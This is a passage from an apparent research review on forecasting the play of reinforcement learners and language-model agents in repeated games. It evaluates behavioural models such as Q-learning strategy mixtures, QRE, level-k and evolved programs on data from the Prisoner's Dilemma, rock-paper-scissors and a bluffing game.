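Individual runs can differ widely from these averages. At δ = 0.90 and R = 40, the Q-learners' average is 39% and the standard deviation across runs is 45 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average. Most pairs must therefore have cooperated nearly always or hardly ever. A model that predicts 39% cooperation in every round would match the average but would describe almost none of the pairs accurately.

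The trained agents remembered one round and no longer explored, so each policy was a list of four moves, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. At R = 48 and δ of 0.90 or more, the most common policy was what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players defect. Two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. The policy's share rose from 56% to 64% as δ went from 0.90 to 0.95, which helps explain why cooperation fell.

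People used different strategies from the Q-learners. In the four versions with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.90, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95% of human play. The Q-learners hardly ever learned grim trigger. People never used win-shift lose-shift, so a list of candidate strategies taken from human experiments would have left out the strategy the Q-learners learned most often.

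Kasberger and colleagues measured how much that omission worsens the fit. They fitted one mixture of strategies from a broad list and another from only the strategies that people used. At δ = 0.95 and R = 48, the broad mixture matched 99% of the agents' moves, and the mixture limited to human strategies matched 65%. Their log-likelihoods were −5,302 and −32,688, a difference far too large for the extra parameters to explain. But the researchers scored both mixtures on the play used to fit them, so the test doesn't show how well either would predict a new game.

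We can get a rough answer from the published strategy shares. We sort the policies into six classes: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, win-shift lose-shift and everything else. We then use the shares from one game to predict what agents learned in the runs at δ = 0.95 and R = 48.

| Source of the predicted shares | Average log score per run |
|---|---|
| δ = 0.90, R = 48 | −1.24 |
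| Equal shares for all six classes | −1.79 |
| δ = 0.95, R = 40 | −2.18 |
| The runs' own shares (best possible) | −1.20 |

Changing the discount factor barely makes the forecast less accurate. Changing the reward makes the forecast worse than treating all six classes as equally likely, because only 9% of runs learned win-shift lose-shift at R = 40. Even with 1,000 seeds per game, the analyst would need a model of how the share of runs in each class depends on the payoffs.

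*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) proposes a rule for when cooperation appears. It considers a population in which some players use grim trigger and the rest always defect. If the share of grim-trigger players is above a threshold, grim trigger earns more and spreads; otherwise it dies out. With Kasberger and colleagues' payoffs, the threshold is 3% at δ = 0.95 and R = 48, and 27% at δ = 0.75 and R = 40. Economists already use this threshold to predict human cooperation. Schaefer also measures how strongly the population is drawn towards each strategy and takes the ratio. Q-learners start to cooperate when this ratio reaches a critical value that depends on δ, the exploration rate and a correction factor.

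He estimated the correction factor from the same simulations, so for Q-learners the rule partly describes results he already had. Without the correction, the rule also predicted where cooperation emerged in existing human experiments, which he hadn't used to derive it. Cooperation rates of people and Q-learners had a correlation above 0.8, but highly correlated rates can still differ in level. In Kasberger and colleagues' data, cooperation generally rises with δ and R for both groups, yet at δ = 0.75 and R = 40 people cooperated in 60% of rounds and Q-learners in fewer than 1%.

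How agents are matched also affects the strategies they learn. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched agents within groups of ten, as in human experiments, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48. An analyst who reruns the training with fixed pairs would therefore predict the wrong strategies for agents that trained in a group.

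Hardly any work from 2025 or 2026 seems to fit several behavioural models to reinforcement learners' moves and rank the models on held-out games or seeds. Research on people is further ahead. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder) predicts human cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a simple model in which learning affects only the first round of each match. Out of sample, this model does at least as well as machine-learning algorithms and models with more parameters. Running the same comparison on Q-learners would require little more than computing time.

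### When the learning algorithm is unknown

When a company doesn't reveal how its bidding program learns, an analyst can assume only that the program has low regret, meaning that over time it earns nearly as much per round as it would have earned by always making the best single move. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) make this assumption instead of assuming Nash equilibrium, and use it to infer how much bidders in advertising auctions value what they are buying. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) uses the same assumption to predict bids.

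Many learning algorithms have low regret, but not all do. Suppose Row plays Up 80% of the time at X = 9 while Column independently plays Left 44% of the time. Row earns 3.28 points per round but could have earned 3.96 by always playing Up. If both players keep these frequencies, as softmax Q-learners with a constant temperature would, Row's average regret stays at 0.68 points per round. Low regret and softmax Q-learning therefore give different predictions, and we can distinguish them with a long enough record of play.

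### Larger games and deep networks

A large game has too many possible strategies for anyone to write out a payoff for each. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys the method of that name, which builds a smaller game from simulations. The analyst picks a few policies, plays them against one another many times and enters the average payoffs in a table. Each policy then counts as a single move, so the analyst can apply equilibrium, QRE or any other model of one-shot play. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) describes an iterative procedure in which the analyst solves the small game, uses the solution to propose new policies, simulates those and solves again.

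The policies can be learning algorithms. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning seller, and the sellers then compete on price. Solving the small game between the designers predicts which settings they will choose, but predicting a price still requires running the sellers.

The reduction loses every strategy the analyst did not include, and *Analyzing Incentives* states that the first table covers "only a small slice of conceivable strategies". It also adds noise. If payoffs vary between matches with a standard deviation of 10 and each entry averages 100 matches, the difference between two entries has a standard error of 1.4 points. At λ = 0.409, an error of that size changes a predicted 50% to 64%. A fair test of the table as a forecast would use training runs that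 were not used to build it.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, so the analyst can no longer read the agent's strategy from four table entries. The share of runs in which agents learn to collude is also uncertain, with a standard error of up to 11 percentage points when there are 20 seeds per condition, as in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026).

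An agent's future actions depend on situations that haven't arisen yet, so full access to its policy isn't enough to determine them. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compares two ways of forecasting these actions. One trains a predictor on the agent's internal states, such as its network activations. The other runs the agent in a simulation of its environment, so the accuracy of the forecasts depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

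An analyst with only a record of play can train an imitation network to predict the agent's next move from the current situation. *Amadeus* (2026) describes a useful test for such networks, although its subjects are human chess players. The test scores each player's held-out moves under that player's own model, a generic model and the models of seven other players. If a player's own model doesn't predict those moves best, it hasn't learned anything specific to that player. The same test could be applied to reinforcement-learned policies trained from different seeds, with each policy treated as a player.

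One of the two methods in *Amadeus* uses only its base model's five most likely moves, plus the move actually played if it is not among them. All the models get the same list, so the comparison is fair, but adding the played move makes the likelihoods too high to use as forecasts, since nobody knows that move in advance. *Amadeus* separately reports how often the original five included the played move.

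Like the models that failed their generative checks, an imitation network may make wrong predictions in situations that the agent rarely reached. It also can't predict what the agent would have learned from other payoffs. For that, the analyst needs the training program or a model that links the payoffs to what the agent learns.

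## What comparisons have found for language-model agents

Outsiders usually can't rerun the training of a commercial language model, so they have to predict how it will play from its recorded games. Wang and colleagues made one of the fullest comparisons of behavioural models on such records, using long matches of rock-paper-scissors.

### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots

Each match lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, or bots. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In 90% of rounds, seven of the bots followed a fixed rule, such as playing the move that beats their own previous move. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves, predicted the next one and played whatever would beat it. A player who chooses all three moves equally often, as in equilibrium, wins a third of the time, but one who works out a bot's pattern can win far more often.

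The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. In November and December 2025, Wang and colleagues had four language models play the same bots: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. Each model played every bot 20 times, making 90,000 choices.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. Late in a match, people won about as often as these three models. GPT-OSS won less often as its matches went on. No group did much better than chance against the hardest fixed-rule bot. Every prompt listed all the earlier rounds, while people had to remember them, so the language models' faster start may be partly due to this record rather than to better reasoning.

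The researchers compared four ways of predicting the moves: equilibrium, the version of experience-weighted attraction that keeps separate attractions for each recent history, a recurrent network, and programs evolved by AlphaEvolve. They scored each by its cross-validated normalised likelihood, which is always 1/3 for equilibrium.

All the other models predicted play much better than equilibrium did. The evolved programs predicted significantly better than experience-weighted attraction for people and for all four language models. They did about as well as the recurrent network for people and GPT-OSS, and better for the other three language models. Because experience-weighted attraction also predicted human play less well than the evolved programs did, its poorer predictions for language models aren't evidence that language models need a special kind of theory.

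The researchers used the odd-numbered matches for the program search and the even-numbered ones for evaluation. They fitted each model's parameters to half of the evaluation matches and scored it on the other half. Every part of the data contains the same agent playing the same 15 bots, so a good score supports forecasts of new matches against those bots. To test forecasts of matches against unfamiliar bots, an analyst could hold out all the matches against one bot at a time.

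They also ran each method three times and reported the run with the best evaluation score. Reporting the best run makes all the scores a little too high and favours methods whose results vary a lot between runs.

### What the evolved programs contain

The best-scoring programs were often complicated, so Wang and colleagues interpreted the simplest program whose normalised likelihood was within 0.005 of the best. The simple program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. A program that scored 0.496 would have a log-likelihood about 0.010 higher per move, which adds up to about 3 over one match and 450 over the 150 evaluation matches. The rule therefore allows clearly worse predictions in exchange for a more readable program, and the simple program may leave out features that are present in the agent's play.

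All five simple programs learn the values of moves and predict the opponent's next move. They differ in how much information they store about the opponent.

| Program fitted to | What it records about the opponent | Numbers stored for this | Learns from moves not played |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | How often each move occurs | 3 | No |
| GPT-OSS 120B | How often each move occurs | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | How often each move follows the last one | 9 | Yes |
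| Gemini 2.5 Pro | How often each move follows the last one | 9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows the last two | 27 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models win more because they model their opponents in more detail. The bots' rules give some reason to doubt this. The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 outperformed people especially against two bots that choose each move based on their own last move and whether they won, lost or tied. A record of which move follows which can't represent that rule, although it can predict the bot's moves while the same result keeps recurring.

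The programs' value tables can represent the rule because they store a separate value for each move after every combination of the two players' last moves, and that combination determines the result. An analyst could test which part of the program matters by removing one part at a time, refitting the program and having it play the bots.

The program for people also describes average play, because the researchers fitted one set of parameters to everyone. They expect expert players would track opponents more closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the programs, so their shared ideas may partly reflect what it tends to write.

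### Predicting one agent with another's program

Wang and colleagues then used each agent's simple program to predict every other agent. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 were nearly interchangeable, with reported gaps from the best program of 0 on Pro's play, 0.005 on Flash's and 0.017 on GPT-5.1's. The program for GPT-OSS predicted the other agents poorly. The human program predicted each language model significantly worse than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs predicted people significantly worse than the human program did.

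However, the researchers refitted each program's parameters to the agent it was predicting. The result shows that one formula can describe several agents, but not that a model fitted to Gemini can predict how GPT-5.1 plays. Testing that would require fitting the parameters to some agents and scoring the predictions on another without refitting.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers also tested the program on matches with all payoffs multiplied by ten. Its normalised likelihood was 0.462, compared with 0.491 with the original payoffs, so it kept about 84% of its log-likelihood lead over uniform play. Both figures come from cross-validation, which fits the parameters to the data at hand, so this comparison also tests the program's formula rather than its ability to forecast.

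The drop is hard to interpret. The published prompt describes each round as a win, tie or loss and never mentions points, so Gemini could not have seen the larger payoffs unless the researchers changed the prompt for this check. The program, however, contains constants that suit the original payoffs. It rescales the payoff so that a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1, and it gives a fixed value of 1 to the move that would have won. If the multiplied payoffs went directly into the program, the rescaled payoff and the fixed value would no longer be on the same scale. The program could then fit worse even if Gemini played as before.

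Wang and colleagues also checked whether the programs reproduce the agents' win rates. They replayed the recorded matches one round at a time and drew a move from the program after each real history. The simulated win rates were close to the real ones, especially against the fixed-rule bots. But each draw was based on the agent's real history, so errors could not build up as they do in a generative check. In Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, the value-learning model gave DeepSeek's moves high probabilities but failed when the model played by itself. A full generative check would be easy in rock-paper-scissors, because the bots can respond to simulated moves.

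### Levels of reasoning in one-shot games

Most studies of language models in one-shot games estimate how deeply or how precisely an agent reasons, and don't test rival predictions on new play. For example, *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, by Jia, Yuan and colleagues, fits a form of QRE with limited levels of reasoning to 22 language models. The table compares its approach with those of three other studies.

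| Study | Behavioural models | How the study tested them |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sarkar | Best reply to the opponent's level, with nothing fitted | Accuracy in four specially built games, with no rival model |
| Liu and colleagues | Level-k and Poisson cognitive hierarchy | Fit to the recorded play |
| Jia and colleagues | QRE with limited levels | Fit to each game separately, compared with uniform play |
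| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | A fitted bluffing rate, equilibrium and QRE | Held-out matches of the same game |

Only Pechon-Elkins and Chun scored rival models on held-out play, and even their test used new matches rather than a new game.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against opponents whose depth of reasoning ranged from level 0 to 9. When the prompt described the opponent, the agents remained accurate across these levels, and their moves matched their written reasoning. When they had to infer the opponent's level from its past moves, accuracy fell sharply, by amounts that varied between games. Agents did better when their written reasoning considered how the opponent was thinking.

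A behavioural model that gives each agent a fixed level would miss this pattern, because it predicts the same move against every opponent. The agent's level should depend on the information it has about the opponent, as it does in CHASE and ToMk. In Sohail and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment, models of this kind performed best for GPT-5 and for DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt.

Zhang and Sarkar also found that errors came from reasoning through the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculating a best reply. A model with noise in the number of steps will therefore probably predict these agents better than one with noise in the choice of move. The two kinds of noise produce different mistakes in the modified 11–20 game, where the best reply to 62 is 60, which earns 84 points with its bonus. An agent that takes one step too few plays 62 and earns only 62 points, while one that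 takes a step too many plays 58 and earns only 58. A logit response to a correctly predicted 62 would instead make 70 the most common mistake, because it earns 70 points without any bonus.

#### When different levels fit equally well

Liu and colleagues fitted their models to 14,400 choices and examined what changes an agent's level. Showing the agents all earlier rounds raised the average level of all six language models, under both level-k and the Poisson hierarchy. Letting an agent first discuss the game with an adviser (another language model of the same type) lowered the level of every agent except DeepSeek's.

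The higher levels estimated for agents with memory may not reflect deeper reasoning. An agent that sees the history can repeat moves that worked, as in value learning, or respond to the opponent's usual move, as in fictitious play. Level-k and the Poisson hierarchy ignore history, so they can represent such learning only as a change in level. Comparing them with a learning model on held-out matches would show whether learning or deeper reasoning better explains the agents' play.

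The level-k estimates have a more basic problem because, as in the penny game, different combinations of level shares and error rates can produce the same behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every level above 0 defects unless it makes an error. An agent that defects 80% of the time could be a mixture of 40% level 0 and 60% error-free level 1, with an average level of 0.6. It could equally be at level 3 all the time with an error rate of 20%.

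#### What fitted depth measures

Jia and colleagues make one change to quantal cognitive hierarchy. They give a level-k agent precision γk, so agents that reason more deeply also choose less noisily. The average level is again τ. They collected 30 choices from each language model in each of 13 games and estimated τ and γ separately for each model and game.

They treat τ as the agent's depth of reasoning, but it varied greatly between games. For OpenAI's o1, τ was 4.74 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic mixed-motive game, where private and joint interests conflict. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.08 in the competitive game and 2.72 in the mixed-motive game.

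The published estimates for 16 of the language models let us check whether depth in one game predicts depth in another. Depth in the basic competitive game correlates at −0.20 with depth in the basic mixed-motive game and at 0.29 with depth in the basic cooperation game. With only 16 models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Depth in the cooperation game does correlate noticeably with depth in the mixed-motive game, at 0.57.

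The payoffs may explain this. The mixed-motive example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where every level above 0 prefers to defect, so a greater "depth" can mean only that the agent defects more often. In the cooperation example, each player gets 8 if both choose the first option and 5 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player who chose the second gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Against a coin-flipper, the first option earns 4 on average and the second earns 6, so level 1 and every higher level prefer the second. An agent that trusts its partner and always picks the first could earn 8, but the fitted model could at best treat it as playing at random.

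Other estimates probably reflect the fitting program more than the agent. In one game with two options, five of the language models have exactly the same estimated depth, τ = 4.225, probably because each repeated a single choice in all 30 trials. If every level above 0 prefers that choice, the highest probability the behavioural model can assign to it is 1 − e^(−τ)/2, which keeps rising with τ. No finite value of τ then fits best, and any value above about 2.1 fits the 30 choices within a conventional 95% limit.

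Jia and colleagues compared how well their model and uniform play fit the choices. But uniform play is a special case of their model, so the model can't do worse on the choices used to fit it. A useful test would be to estimate τ and γ in 12 games and predict the choices in the thirteenth.

Giving the agent a demographic persona also changed its fitted depth. For example, describing GPT-4o as female raised its depth. An estimate made with one prompt may therefore not apply to another prompt, even within the same game.

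### One bluffing rate against equilibrium and QRE

Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared several models on held-out matches of their bluffing game. Each player holds a number from 1 to 6 and can claim to hold a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who makes a mistaken challenge loses 2 points, and the other player gains 2.

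In the equilibrium the researchers calculated, a player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a higher number, so players bluff two thirds of the time when their number is 3 or lower. The researchers scored predictions of whether the agent would bluff in those cases. They split the matches at random five times, each time using 70% for fitting and 30% for testing. The table gives the average log-likelihood per decision on the test matches for the five language models with usable data.

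| Agent | Share of bluffs | One fitted rate | Constant 2/3 | QRE | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | −0.620 | −0.615 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | −0.608 | −0.611 | −0.680 | −0.693 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.63 | −0.650 | −0.644 | −0.691 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.29 | −0.605 | −0.899 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 | −0.363 | −1.020 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

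The constant prediction of 2/3 uses only the average rate from equilibrium. It predicted the three agents whose rates happen to be close to 2/3 well and the other two badly. The full equilibrium, which uses the private number to predict whether an agent bluffs or makes an honest claim, failed for every agent. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, although in equilibrium it should always bluff with a 1 and never with a 3.

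These figures also show that a single rate misses some of the variation in Claude Haiku's decisions. If Claude Haiku received the three numbers equally often, a model with a separate rate for each would have an average log-likelihood of about −0.51 on the data used to fit it, compared with −0.58 for the single rate. Over the 649 recorded decisions, that is a difference of about 46 in total log-likelihood for two extra parameters. The single rate still beat the competing models because they predicted the wrong pattern.

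#### Why QRE did no better than a coin flip

Two modelling choices weaken the QRE result as evidence against QRE. Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated λ using payoffs from an earlier description of the game, not the payoffs that the agents faced. They also used a fixed rule to guess how likely each agent thought a challenge was, whereas QRE requires those expectations to be correct. They disclose both choices and warn against treating λ as a measure of rationality.

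With those payoffs and an expected challenge rate of 40%, claiming 6 as a bluff is worth 3.2 points. An honest claim is worth 1.24 with a 1, 2.24 with a 2 and 3.24 with a 3. Bluffing therefore gains the most with a 1, which is when Claude Haiku bluffed least. GPT-4o-mini hardly ever bluffed, even though these payoffs usually favour bluffing. No positive λ can produce either pattern, so the best-fitting λ is close to zero, where the model predicts bluffing and honesty about equally often. A fair test would use the real payoffs and solve for each player's response to the other's noisy play.

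The value of λ also depended on which part of the decision the researchers scored. When they fitted λ to the agents' exact claims, from 1 to 6, GPT-4o-mini had the highest value of the five agents, 1.11. When they scored only whether GPT-4o-mini bluffed, QRE predicted its choices no better than a coin flip. If λ were read as a measure of rationality, the same agent would seem the most rational of the five under the first scoring and completely random under the second.

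#### Changing the description of the game

Predicting an agent's play from a single bluffing rate can also fail if the prompt changes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the game to two agents in three ways, and each agent played against itself. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time with all three descriptions. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original story, but 67% with a formal description and 65% with a bare list of payoffs. With the formal description, a forecast of 8% would have an average log-likelihood of about −1.74 per decision, far worse than the −0.69 of a 50% forecast.

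The story may not be the only cause. Only the original prompt used the word "bluff", and only the new ones repeated the range of permitted claims each round. Finding out which change mattered would require varying each one separately.

### How long a fitted model lasts

A behavioural model can also become outdated because the agent it describes changes or is withdrawn. Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected their main data in February 2026. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o-mini, and Google scheduled the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash for March. A model of either agent can now help with forecasts only if it also describes a successor.

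Newer language models have done much better at rock-paper-scissors than older ones. In a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues, language models played ten-round matches against bots. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play, and GPT-4 noticed some patterns but did worse than people. Wang and colleagues compare these results with their own, in which the Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5.1 did better than people. Some of the difference may come from their longer matches, since ten rounds give an agent little time to find a pattern. A behavioural model with no memory of the opponent might have been adequate for GPT-3.5, but it would miss much of what makes GPT-5.1 predictable.

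An update can change how a language model plays without making it larger. In Teo's experiment, training a model to follow instructions affected its first contributions to the public good more than the model's size did.

Comparing two versions requires valid data from both. When Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 78% of its replies were empty, and the software recorded each of them as a defection. In the first release of their work, Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the model as timing its defections strategically. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, returned no empty replies in the bluffing game. Anyone comparing the recorded moves of the two versions would have mistaken a change in how often the agent answered for a dramatic change in strategy.

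#### Forecasting an unfamiliar agent

When a new language model appears, an analyst could start by predicting its play from that of other language models. As a rough test, we predict how often each of the five agents bluffs from the average rate of the other four, without using any of its own play. The average log-likelihood per decision is between −0.72 and −0.85, worse than a coin flip for all five. This is partly because their rates average almost exactly 50%, so leaving out an agent that often bluffs pushes the forecast below 50%, and leaving out one that rarely bluffs pushes it above. Still, the average gives no useful information about a new agent in this game. By comparison, the agents' own fitted rates scored between −0.36 and −0.65 on held-out matches.

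A small sample of the new agent's own choices may help more. With ten independent decisions, the standard error of an estimated bluffing rate is at most about 16 percentage points. Such a sample is usually enough to distinguish agents with very different rates, such as GPT-4o-mini (11%) and Claude Haiku (73%), but not agents with similar rates, such as Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3 (63%).

#### Noticing that an agent has changed

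An analyst can monitor a fitted model by continuing to score it on new play. Suppose an update lowers Row's chance of playing Up in the penny game at X = 9 from 80% to 60%. A model that predicts 60% then gains an average of 0.105 in log-likelihood per move over the old model, so it needs about 29 independent moves to build a lead of 3. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and if the chance of Up falls only to 75%, the same lead takes about 400 moves.

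The new moves should come from the same prompt and settings as the old ones, so that a change in the wording isn't mistaken for a change in the agent. Pechon-Elkins and Chun put the cost of their 1,855 matches and additional experiments at about $80, so it is practical to repeat the whole comparison after an update, including the behavioural models that lost the first time. The model that best predicted the old version may not be the best for the new one.
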